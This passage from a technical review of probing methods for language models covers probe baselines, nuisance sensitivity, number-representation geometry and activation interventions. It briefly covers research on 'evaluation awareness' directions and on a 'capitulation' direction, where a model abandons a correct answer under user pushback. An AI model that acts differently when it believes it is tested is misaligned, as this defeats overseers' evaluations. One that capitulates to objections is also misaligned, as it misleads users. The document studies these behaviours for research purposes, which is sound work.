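The Othello study shows how much a probe's measured success depends on the choice of floor. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's own colour. Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that probes could read the state of each square from its activations. Garg's strictest floor uses which player placed each disc, and when, but ignores all flips. It reaches 80% accuracy on whether a square is black, white or empty. A linear probe on the activations reaches 74%,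 which is below the floor. A nonlinear probe reaches 89%, which recovers 45% of the headroom between the floor and perfect accuracy. Against a weaker floor based only on the square's position and the move number, the nonlinear probe would recover 72%.

The conclusion depends on how the squares are labelled. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues relabelled them as belonging to the player about to move, the opponent, or nobody. With those labels, a linear probe reaches 99% and recovers 92% of the headroom above the strictest floor. Garg also tested linear probes on the disc placements and activations together. Adding the activations raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for the relative labels and not at all for black and white. This combined test is useful when a probe scores below the floor, because the activations could lack some of what O contains and still add something new.

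Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported a linear direction that separates true from false statements. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, Garg's text predictor reached 97% to 99% accuracy when trained and tested on the same dataset, so a probe could score only slightly higher. Testing on a new dataset is more informative. After training on the two number datasets, the text predictor scored at chance (49%) on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B both scored 97%.

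Probes trained only on "larger than" statements transferred badly to "smaller than" statements, with 7% accuracy for the 13B model and 55% for the 70B model. The 7% is far below chance, so the 13B probe had found a consistent signal other than truth. A probe that tracked whether the first number was bigger would behave this way, because a bigger first number makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false.

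For user demographics, probes score little or no higher than the floor set by a text predictor. Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted probes to the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B to classify users by socioeconomic status, education, gender and age, and reported accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg's text predictor reached 92% to 98%, and every probe score fell within the predictor's confidence interval. Language models had written the conversations by playing users with given attributes, so the text contained clues to those attributes by design. Some of the clues depended on the style of the model that wrote the conversations, since a text predictor trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scored only 76% to 90% on Llama-2-Chat's. These data cannot show whether Llama-2-Chat represents its user.

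### Equal accuracy, different measurements

A probe can recover most of the headroom and still mix the target with something else. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why accuracy can't reveal this. Suppose the target T and a nuisance variable N are each 0 or 1. One probe returns T, and another returns T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the second probe returns 0 or 0.5 when T is 0, and 1 or 1.5 when T is 1. Both probes rank every positive case above every negative case, so both have an AUROC of 1. But when N changes and T stays the same, only the second probe's reading changes.

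When a probe for a continuous target also picks up a nuisance variable, its R² falls, but only slightly if the two variables are correlated. Suppose the target T and the nuisance N both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a probe returns T + 0.5N, rescaled to fit T as well as possible. Its R² is about 0.96, yet a change in N alone moves the reading half as far as an equal change in T.

Klein measured this dependence by editing texts so that only the nuisance changed. The sensitivity score is the average change in the reading divided by the average gap between the two target classes. A score of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means changing the nuisance moves the reading as far as changing the target class would. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, with 70 standard linear probes in each setting across seven layers. Klein made the target and nuisance agree in 90%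 of the training examples.

The table shows the range of sensitivity among probes statistically equivalent to the most accurate one. A probe counted as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between its AUROC and that of the most accurate probe lay within ±0.01.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
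| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

In restaurant reviews, rewriting only the comments on the food could move a probe's "service" reading in Qwen2.5-7B 83% of the way from one class to the other. Accuracy was also not a usable guide to which probes were better. Among competitive probes, its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

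These figures depend on the edits changing only what they were meant to change. People wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. Klein kept an edit only if two language models judged it acceptable, which left 41% of the restaurant edits and 93% of the biography edits. As a control, replacing neutral words with synonyms changed the readings very little. The negation edits are the least trustworthy. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted ones, and one judged that 12% had altered the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text, while the other put the figure at 22%.

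The dependence came mainly from the correlation in the training data. Probes trained on correlated data came to depend on first-person wording at least as much as on negation, even though negation goes with negative opinions and first-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive product reviews. When Klein removed the correlation between target and nuisance, the net shift stayed within 0.08 of zero for biographies and both kinds of product review.

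Decorrelated training was less effective for restaurant reviews. Qwen2.5-7B's near-best probes still had net shifts of 0.02 to 0.28. Shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out, so the median probe had a net shift of 0.07 but an average absolute shift of 0.25. The training was likely less effective partly because the model's directions for food and service opinions are closely aligned, with a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83, where 1 would mean the same direction. A probe that follows one will partly follow the other, no matter how balanced its training data is.

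Choosing a less sensitive probe reduces accuracy only slightly. Klein's most reliable rule for standard probes was to pick the one with the highest AUROC on development examples where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the food and criticise the service. This requires nuisance labels but no edited texts. For Qwen2.5-7B on restaurant reviews, the rule lowered sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 and test AUROC by 0.012. Klein also fitted probes after removing the directions that separate the nuisance classes. When the rule could choose from these as well, sensitivity fell to 0.34 and test AUROC dropped by 0.007. For biographies, sensitivity fell from 0.22 to 0.03 and test AUROC dropped by 0.002.

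Each of Klein's tests covers one named nuisance, so a probe that passes may still depend on something nobody thought to test.

### The prompts used to build a direction

Some researchers build a direction without fitting it to the data they test it on. They average the activations from two sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. The wording of the prompts then affects the measurement.

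Noël examined this for evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of whether someone is testing it. Researchers look for it by subtracting activations on prompts that read like ordinary use from activations on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, giving 36 pairs, and put the same task text in all of them. Each model's score was the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

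Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both their correlations lie within this range. A correlation over four models is fragile, but the sign also varied with the framing across six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2.

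The directions also differed between framing pairs, with an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. When Noël kept the framing pair and changed the task items, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995.

Adding framing pairs would improve the score's reliability far more than adding test items. Noël estimated how reliably the score distinguishes between the Qwen2.5 models, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.80 is a conventional minimum. With one framing pair and one sample of items, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54. If models differ as much as the published scores imply, about nine framing pairs would be enough to reach 0.80. These estimates are rough and rest on four models, but the difference is large enough to favor adding framings over items.

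Noël also adapted the control task to these directions. The control randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which removes the meaning but keeps the rest of the procedure. Even a meaningless direction gets a score above zero when the best of many layers is chosen. The controls reached 70% to 116% of the scores that one of the two studies had published for four Qwen2.5 models. One model scored clearly higher than its control with one of the two prompt formats in the study's released code, and two different models did with the other format.

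Another problem is that a classifier using only word counts separated the test items with an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier was trained on labels for similar items and the directions were not, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the classifier's score does show that a direction could separate these items by picking up their format.

### Checks to run, in order

None of these checks tests whether the model uses what the probe reads.

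1. Repeat the whole procedure with random labels, including the choice of layer. If the score stays close to the original, the probe's capacity or the search over layers explains most of it. Use a simpler probe or more data.
2. Declare a simple description of the input before looking at the probe's score, and find the floor. If the probe scores at or below it, the result does not show that the model adds anything to the text. Test whether adding the activations to the simple description improves the prediction, or find examples in which the text does not give the answer away.
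3. Estimate the ceiling, or state that it is assumed to be 1. If there is little headroom, no probe score on these data can settle the question. If a score drops on new data, calculate the share before blaming the model's representation.
4. Test the probe on a different kind of input, as with ordinary and scientific notation. If it fails, it reads the quantity only within the kind of data used to fit it.
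5. Name the likely nuisances and edit each one while holding the target fixed. If the reading moves, it measures a mixture. Balance the training data, remove the nuisance directions or choose a less sensitive probe, then repeat the edits.
6. Rebuild the direction with several wordings of the prompts and report every score. If the ranking of models changes with the wording, the scores can't support a comparison between models.

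## Finding the shape of a number representation

A probe can pass all of these checks and still miss part of how a model represents a number, because it reads position along a single direction. A model may represent a number's size along one direction and its last digit along several others, which a probe for size would not detect. To look for such structure, researchers study the representational geometry, the pattern of distances among the activations for different numbers. This geometry affects which readouts will work, which numbers they will confuse, and what change to an activation should turn one number into another.

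### What the candidate shapes predict

Equal distances represent equal differences on a linear scale and equal ratios on a logarithmic scale, so on a logarithmic scale 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. In a digit-circle code, each digit of a number has its own circle with ten evenly spaced points. A sinusoidal code represents a number by the heights of several waves at that number. A wave with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it has the same height at 3, 13 and 23. Each wave has a cosine and a sine version, which together trace a circle.

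Two numbers can also be close only in spelling. Their edit distance is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

The table gives the distances each code predicts. All circles have radius 1, and 10 is treated as 010 for the digit circles. Distances can be meaningfully compared only within a row.

| Code | 10 and 19 | 19 and 20 | 10 and 20 | 100 and 200 |
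|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Logarithmic (base 2) | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| One circle per digit | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Spelling (edit distance) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The linear and logarithmic codes both put 19 next to 20, but the digit circles put 19 closer to 10 than to 20, because 19 and 10 differ in only one digit. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 have the same values at 10, 20, 100 and 200, so a model that used them would also need another way to represent size.

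Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a shape that has both parts. They model the activation for a number a as

h_a = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a fitted matrix that turns these nine values into an activation. The first entry is a line, and each cosine and sine pair is a circle. A line combined with one circle traces a corkscrew, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix. On this helix, 10 and 20 coincide on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 and lie 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 100. The numbers 100 and 200 would coincide on all four circles, and only the line would separate them. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the main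 direction of variation jumps at 100, so three-digit numbers may have a different arrangement.

### Why a linear probe can score well on several shapes

A linear probe needs only one direction along which activations rise with the number. Several of these shapes have one, including the helix, which has it by construction. If a model placed the numbers from 100 to 999 exactly at their logarithms, a linear probe for the raw value would still have an R² of about 0.93, because the logarithm curves only gently over that range. Even if a model represented the numbers from 0 to 999 only by placing each digit on a circle, a linear probe could reach an R² of about 0.63.

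A nearly perfect linear fit can be too imprecise for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. They added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on that line. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 leaves a root-mean-square error of about 1.6, but an exact whole-number answer requires an error below about half a unit.

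Circles tolerate more noise than a line of values, which may be why models use them. Levy and Geva give the example of 120 with a 1% error. On a line, 120 becomes 121, but in a digit code the same relative error is too small to change any digit.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares shapes through the distances between all pairs of activations. It has five steps:

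1. Choose a set of items and collect an activation for each. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli used 26 numbers from 1 to 1000 and averaged each one's activations over five sentences, such as "The number 20 is a quantity".
2. Measure the distance between every pair of activations. For 26 numbers there are 325 pairs.
3. Calculate the distance that each candidate shape predicts for the same pairs.
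4. Rank the pairs from closest to farthest, once by measured distance and once by predicted distance, and correlate the two rankings.
5. Shuffle the number labels many times and repeat the correlation, to learn how high it gets by chance. This is a Mantel test. It shuffles numbers and not pairs, because all 325 distances come from the same 26 activations.

For example, the linear scale predicts a larger distance between 700 and 1000 (300) than between 1 and 10 (9). The logarithmic scale predicts a smaller one (0.5 versus 3.3). The scale that gets more of these orderings right has the higher correlation.

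RSA fits no weights to the labels, so it can't overfit in the way a probe with thousands of weights can. But it counts each direction in proportion to how much the activations vary along it, so a number code in low-variance directions barely affects the result. Because it uses only ranks, it also can't distinguish a logarithm from other curves that compress large numbers smoothly.

### Weber's law and logarithmic geometry

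Weber's law, from nineteenth-century research on perception, is that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the size of the stimulus. Someone who can barely tell 10 from 12 could barely tell 100 from 120. The proportion, 0.2 in this case, is called the Weber fraction.

Cacioli tested whether language models show the same regularity. Small numbers are far more common in text than large ones, and a system with limited capacity does best when it gives common values more room, which produces a roughly logarithmic scale. Cacioli counted about 6 million whole numbers from 1 to 1000 in 500,000 web documents and found that the frequency of a number n fell roughly as n to the power −0.77, which is close enough to the pattern this argument requires.

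The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They covered numbers, durations from one second to one year, and lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres, at each of the 16 layers in the upper half of each model. The logarithmic shape fitted better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of model, domain and layer. For numbers in Llama, the RSA correlation at the best layers was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic shape and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. The logarithmic shape also fitted better in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which Cacioli added later, though the correlations were somewhat weaker.

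The evidence is stronger for compression in general than for an exact logarithm. For durations, a milder power-law compression fitted better than the logarithm at 9 of Llama's 16 layers and 4 of Mistral's.

Cacioli also tested whether something other than size caused the pattern. Difference in log-magnitude explained 55–63% of the variance in the distances and difference in digit count explained 8–15%, each after controlling for the other. Nouns with about the same probability under the models as the numbers showed no similar gradient, which is evidence against word frequency as the cause.

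This control accounts for digit count but not the digits themselves, so it does not test for digit circles. The choice of numbers also makes periodic codes hard to detect, because 16 of the 17 values from 10 upward are multiples of ten, and waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 put all multiples of ten at the same point. Cacioli planned to search for periodic structure only if the other shapes fitted poorly. They did not, so the search never ran, and the study gives little evidence against periodic codes.

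### Geometry without matching behaviour

Cacioli then tested whether the models could compare quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time, and its accuracy rose with the ratio between the two quantities. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the usual human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral was right 74.8% of the time, and the absolute difference predicted its accuracy better than the ratio did. On pairs of ordinary numerals, Mistral scored 50% because it favoured one answer position, much as the earlier version of Mistral-7B did in Yuchi and colleagues' experiments.

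Both models performed at chance on durations and lengths, with 47% to 50% correct, even though their geometry for these was also logarithmic. The questions mixed units, as in comparing one year with 200 days, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the sizes. This weakens the evidence that geometry does not guarantee ability. A separate check showed that the models' activations for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less similar than those for different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli had preregistered a plan to repeat the tests in a single unit if this happened, but did not do so.

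To test whether the models used the size direction, Cacioli fitted a linear probe for log-magnitude and shifted activations along the probe's direction while the models compared quantities. At layer 5 of Llama, the shift changed the answer probabilities by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as shifts in random directions. The effect was less specific at layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry was strongest, and was only 1.2 times as large as that of random shifts.

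That contrast rests mainly on two layers of one model. In Mistral, the ratio fell only from 2.9 at layer 13 to 2.3 at layer 22. The paper also gives the size of the layer-23 effect in Llama as 0.001 in one place and 0.011 in another.

The probe behind these interventions had an R² of 1.0 at every layer. Cacioli warns that this is not evidence about the model, because the probe had 4,096 weights and was fit to only 26 averaged activations. The score therefore could not be used to choose a layer. As a check, Cacioli confirmed that the first principal component of the 26 activations, the direction in which they varied most, correlated with log-magnitude at above 0.8. This makes the probe's direction plausible, but many other directions would fit 26 points equally well.

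### How the spread of activations changes with size

In biological systems, the noise in internal estimates of a quantity also grows in proportion to the quantity, a pattern known as scalar variability. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, looked for this pattern in the same activations from Llama and Mistral, and in activations from the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has had no instruction tuning. Cacioli measured how far each number's five activations, one per sentence, spread around their average. If the spread for a number n grows as n to the power α, scalar variability means α = 1.

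The spread instead fell as numbers grew, at all 16 layers in all three models. Along the main size direction, α averaged −0.19 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, −0.21 for Mistral and −0.085 for the base model. These values imply that the spread is 44% to 77% smaller at 1000 than at 1. Across the whole activation space, the decline was 19% to 27%. It shrank to between 3% and 6% after Cacioli removed the shift that each sentence caused equally in all numbers.

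A model computes essentially the same activation each time it processes the same text, so this spread measures the effect of context, not random noise. Cacioli suggests that small numbers vary more because they appear in more kinds of text. A number's frequency in text correlates strongly with its spread, at 0.83 to 0.85, but frequency falls steadily as numbers grow, so the correlation cannot show whether frequency or size explains the spread. Five sentences per number is also a small sample.

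The result doesn't conflict with Weber's law, which can arise from constant noise on a logarithmic scale or from noise that grows with size on a linear scale.

### Circles for digits

Levy and Geva started from models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one. A noisy estimate of the total would usually be off by small amounts instead.

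They therefore fitted a separate circular probe for each digit position, with the digit d at the point (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)). They trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others. From layer 3 onward, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Similar probes for digits in other bases mostly scored below 20%, except in base 5, where they reached 67% and 72%. A single circular probe for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time.

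They also tested whether Llama 3 8B used the circles. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they reversed the activation along the two directions of one digit's probe, which should move that digit halfway around its circle and turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact target in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in 47% to 50%, typically with the digit off by one. Changing the number with a linear probe gave the exact target less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact matches means that the model may also encode numbers in other ways, or may have already moved the information elsewhere before the intervention.

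### Testing the helix by patching

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix on addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They ran a model on a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the activation for the correct number. If the helix preserved the information the model uses to add, the correct answer's logit (the model's raw score for that token) should rise.

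They compared inserting the helix with inserting the full activation and three other approximations: the activation's nine strongest principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table shows the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise from the full activation.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
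|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 (odd or even) | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

Even the full activation raised the logit by only 0.98 on the odd-or-even task, compared with at least 5.48 on the other tasks, so small differences look large in that task's row.

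For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the full activation, and removing the line reduced this only slightly, so the circles evidently carry most of what GPT-J needs to add. For division, multiplication and the equation, the nine principal components did better than the helix, so the activations contain structure that the helix leaves out.

Two controls make overfitting an unlikely explanation. The helix still outperformed the principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched only the rest. When they fitted it to the numbers in a random order, patching it in had no effect on the answers. The helix also predicted where numbers left out of the fit would fall. After fitting the circle of period 100 without any number ending in 3, they found that 93 landed between 89 and 95.

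They propose that the models add by rotation, as on a clock face. On a circle of ten points, moving five steps from 7 leads to 2, the last digit of 12. In GPT-J, they traced how attention moves the two input helices to the last token, where the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum. They could not isolate how the MLPs combine the inputs, and the helix for the sum explained less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's. GPT-J's errors fit the proposal, since 46% of its wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too low and 28% exactly 10 too high. On circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, these answers fall at the same points as the right one.

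### Sinusoidal codes in different models

Štefánik and colleagues used RSA to compare models with each other instead of with a theoretical shape. They took the starting vectors for number tokens in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For every pair of models, the pattern of similarities among numbers matched more closely than the pattern among randomly chosen tokens did. The eight models also had the same 63 strongest wave frequencies, although they chose 63 because it was the largest count that gave perfect agreement.

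Their best probe assumes a sinusoidal code. It computes a set of features z_j from the activation, gives each whole number n from 0 to 999 the score

score(n) = Σ_j z_j · a_j · sin(f_j·n + φ_j)

and picks the number with the highest score. Training sets the amplitude a_j, frequency f_j and phase φ_j of each wave.

How much of a long number could be recovered depended on the readout method. Llama 3.2 1B splits long numbers into tokens of up to three digits. A sinusoidal probe applied to the activation at the last token recovered the preceding token with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy for the fifth token back was close to zero. The tuned lens, a general-purpose method that translates activations into word predictions, recovered number tokens no more than two places back, and then only about half the time. Someone who used only the tuned lens would have concluded that the model retains much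 less of the number than it does.

### When a periodic pattern is only a pattern

Researchers often detect periodic codes with a Fourier transform, which splits the vectors for a run of numbers into waves and measures the strength of each. A spike at period 10 means that the vectors for numbers with the same last digit have something in common on average. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, from transformers to older word vectors. The same spikes appear even in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text.

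Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read a number's last digit. The spike measures how far apart the averages of the ten last-digit groups are. A probe can separate the groups only if the numbers within each group also vary little in the directions that distinguish the averages. Otherwise the groups overlap, however strong the spike is.

They then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and used probes to try to read the last digit from each number's starting vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 85 for a transformer and 78 for Gated DeltaNet. Probes on an LSTM, an older type of network, stayed at chance, even though the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

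The training text made a similar difference. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the transformer's spikes remained but its probe score fell to chance. When they swapped number sequences between texts, the score fell to 29. The code a probe can read therefore depends on which numbers occur in which contexts, while the spikes can arise from the number frequencies alone.

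This weakens any claim based only on a spectrum, but it does not undermine the evidence for periodic codes in large language models. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in pretrained models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The periods seem to come from the way people write numbers. Small models trained only on addition had readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10 when the numbers were in base 10, and for 3, 5 and 15 when they were in base 15.

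Fourier results can also depend on small choices. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the spike at period 2 in GPT-J when they analysed 360 numbers but not when they analysed 361.

### Numbers as strings

A model encounters "911" as a quantity in some texts and as a label in others. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then predicted the ratings from distance on a logarithmic scale and from edit distance.

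On average, logarithmic distance alone had an R² of 0.61, edit distance alone had 0.21, and the two together had 0.73. Replacing logarithmic distance with linear distance lowered the combined R² to 0.57. The R² for edit distance fell to 0.16 when the prompt marked the numbers as integers and rose to 0.31 when it marked them as strings. Edit distance therefore mattered more or less depending on context, but it still had some effect when the prompt marked the numbers as integers.

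These ratings come from the model's answers rather than its activations, so on their own they show the geometry only indirectly. Marjieh and colleagues also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and report the same mixture in its activations. A probe for size therefore needs to be checked for the influence of spelling. For example, 331 differs from 231 in one digit and from 357 in two, but it is much closer in value to 357.

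### A count that the model keeps itself

Models also use curved codes for quantities that the text doesn't state. To predict line breaks in a document with fixed-width lines, a model must track the length of the current line. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that one of the company's models represents the number of characters since the last line break along a curve in activation space. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky looked for the same curve in open models, using 1,000 web documents that they wrapped into 150-character lines.

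At the best layer, a linear probe for the character count had an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.79 in Llama3.1-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. Sinii and Balagansky then averaged the activations at each count and looked for the directions in which the averages varied most. Three directions covered 97% of this variation in Llama3.1-8B, and along them the averages formed a smooth, helix-like curve ordered by count. In GPT-2, three directions covered 79%, and the curve was less regular. The four sizes of GPT-2 also predicted only 12% to 20% of the line breaks in the task.

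A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into dictionary features, only a few of which are active at once. These features suggest how the curve arises. In Llama3.1-8B, one feature was most active around 62 characters into the line, and others peaked at other positions. As the count grows, different features become active, and the activation turns in a new direction each time. A single linear probe would miss much of this structure.

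Gemma-3-4B shows the risk of relying on a linear score. Its linear probe had an R² of only 0.49, yet three directions covered 98% of the variation among its average activations, and every Gemma 3 model tested predicted at least 64% of line breaks. The curve may bend too much for a linear probe, or averaging may hide wide scatter among individual activations. These results are correlational because Sinii and Balagansky did not change the activations to see whether the predicted line breaks moved.

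### Which findings fit together

Logarithmic distances and periodic codes are compatible, since a model can store size in some directions and remainders in others. RSA mostly reflects whichever part varies more. Cacioli's study used mostly round numbers, so nearly all the measurable variation was in size. Zhu and colleagues' finding, which Cacioli cites as evidence for a linear scale, is also compatible with logarithmic distances, because their linear probes predicted the logarithm of the number.

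It is less clear whether the size component is linear or compressed. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a straight line in a, and found that the first principal component of GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 is roughly linear. Cacioli found strong compression from 1 to 1000. The two studies used different models, layers and ranges, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did not compare their line with a logarithmic term. Their patching results don't resolve the question, because patching with the circles alone worked almost as well as including the line.

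The digit circles and the helix largely describe the same thing. They are identical for the last digit, since a digit circle is a wave with period 10, but they differ for the tens digit. Between 19 and 20, the angle for the tens digit jumps by 36 degrees on a digit circle but moves by 3.6 degrees on a smooth wave with period 100. A digit probe could read the tens digit from either one by rounding, and a half turn adds 50 in both, so Levy and Geva's probe accuracy and interventions cannot distinguish them. Measuring the angle at 19 and 20 could show which description is correct.

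Even when sinusoidal probes succeed, the representation may still have a linear size component. Training can give the probes very long periods, and a wave whose period is much longer than the range of numbers is almost straight over that range.

Digit circles may also explain some of the spelling effect, because numbers that share most of their digits are close both on the circles and in edit distance. The two measures make different predictions about how close 200 and 600 are to 100. Both numbers are one edit away from 100, but on the circle for the hundreds digit, 200 is next to 100 and 600 is directly opposite it.

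The behavioural results are harder to reconcile. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to compare numbers that differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds, whereas Weber's law predicts that differences in the hundreds are the easiest to judge. Cacioli found the predicted effect of ratio in the instruction-tuned version of the model, but with quantities in mixed formats. On ordinary numerals, that version was right 99.9% of the time, which is too accurate for an effect to show. The results may differ because the model compares numerals digit by digit and uses approximate size when the formats differ, but neither study tested this.

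A linear probe for the logarithm is a reasonable way to read a number's order of magnitude, but circular or sinusoidal probes are better for reading its exact value. Test numbers should include some that aren't round, pairs on either side of a carry such as 19 and 20, and values on both sides of 100, because the candidate shapes imply different results for these numbers.

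## Testing whether the model uses the quantity that was read

Probe scores and distances between activations can show that a quantity can be read from a model's activations, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Most interventions change the activation h along a unit vector v and leave the part of h orthogonal to v unchanged.

### Adding, swapping and removing

The simplest intervention adds a chosen amount c of the direction:

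h′ = h + c · v

For a probe with weights w, the smallest change to the activations that raises the reading by δ is δ · w / ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With the weights (2, −1) used earlier, ‖w‖² is 5, so raising the reading by 5 means adding (2, −1), which changes the activations from (3, 2) to (5, 1). The researcher has to choose δ, and a large δ can produce activations that no real text would.

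Swapping, or an interchange intervention, takes the amount from a second input. The model runs on a source input and a base input, and the base activation receives the source's component along v:

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is (3, 2) and the source activation is (8, 2). The activations' components along v are 3.4 and 6.4. Adding 3 × v to the base gives (4.8, 4.4), whose component is also 6.4. A real input produced this new component, and we can use the source's known value to predict what the output should become.

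Ablation removes the component altogether:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

Ablation removes the component along v, which turns (3, 2) into (0.96, −0.72). It is a weaker test for quantities than swapping because it can show that the output depends on something along v, but not that a larger component means a larger number.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, used ablation to study capitulation, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. For each model, they averaged the differences between activations before a reversal and activations before a repeated correct answer, then removed the resulting direction at every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.778 on held-out questions, and ablating it cut reversals by 4.8 percentage points, about a quarter of them. Ablation had no detectable effect in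 Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUROC was 0.710, or in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the AUROC was below their preset threshold of 0.70.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts whether a direction matters to the model. Three models are weak evidence for this. The 95% confidence interval is a fall of 1.2 to 8.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and ranges from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the two effects could be the same size.

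### Learning a direction from its effects

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for a direction by trying interventions instead of predicting labels. For a single direction it works as follows:

1. Freeze the model's weights and start from a random direction v.
2. Take a base input and a source input, swap the component along v, and let the model finish its run.
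3. Compare the output with the output that the source's value calls for, and calculate the error.
4. Adjust v slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with other pairs.
5. Test the final direction on new pairs.

DAS can also learn several directions together by rotating the activation space and swapping the first k coordinates of the rotated vectors. A variant called Boundless DAS also learns k. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) defines as the share of cases where the output after the swap matches the prediction.

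Researchers can therefore compare a probe with DAS. If the two find similar directions for the same quantity, the probe has probably found something the model uses.

### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

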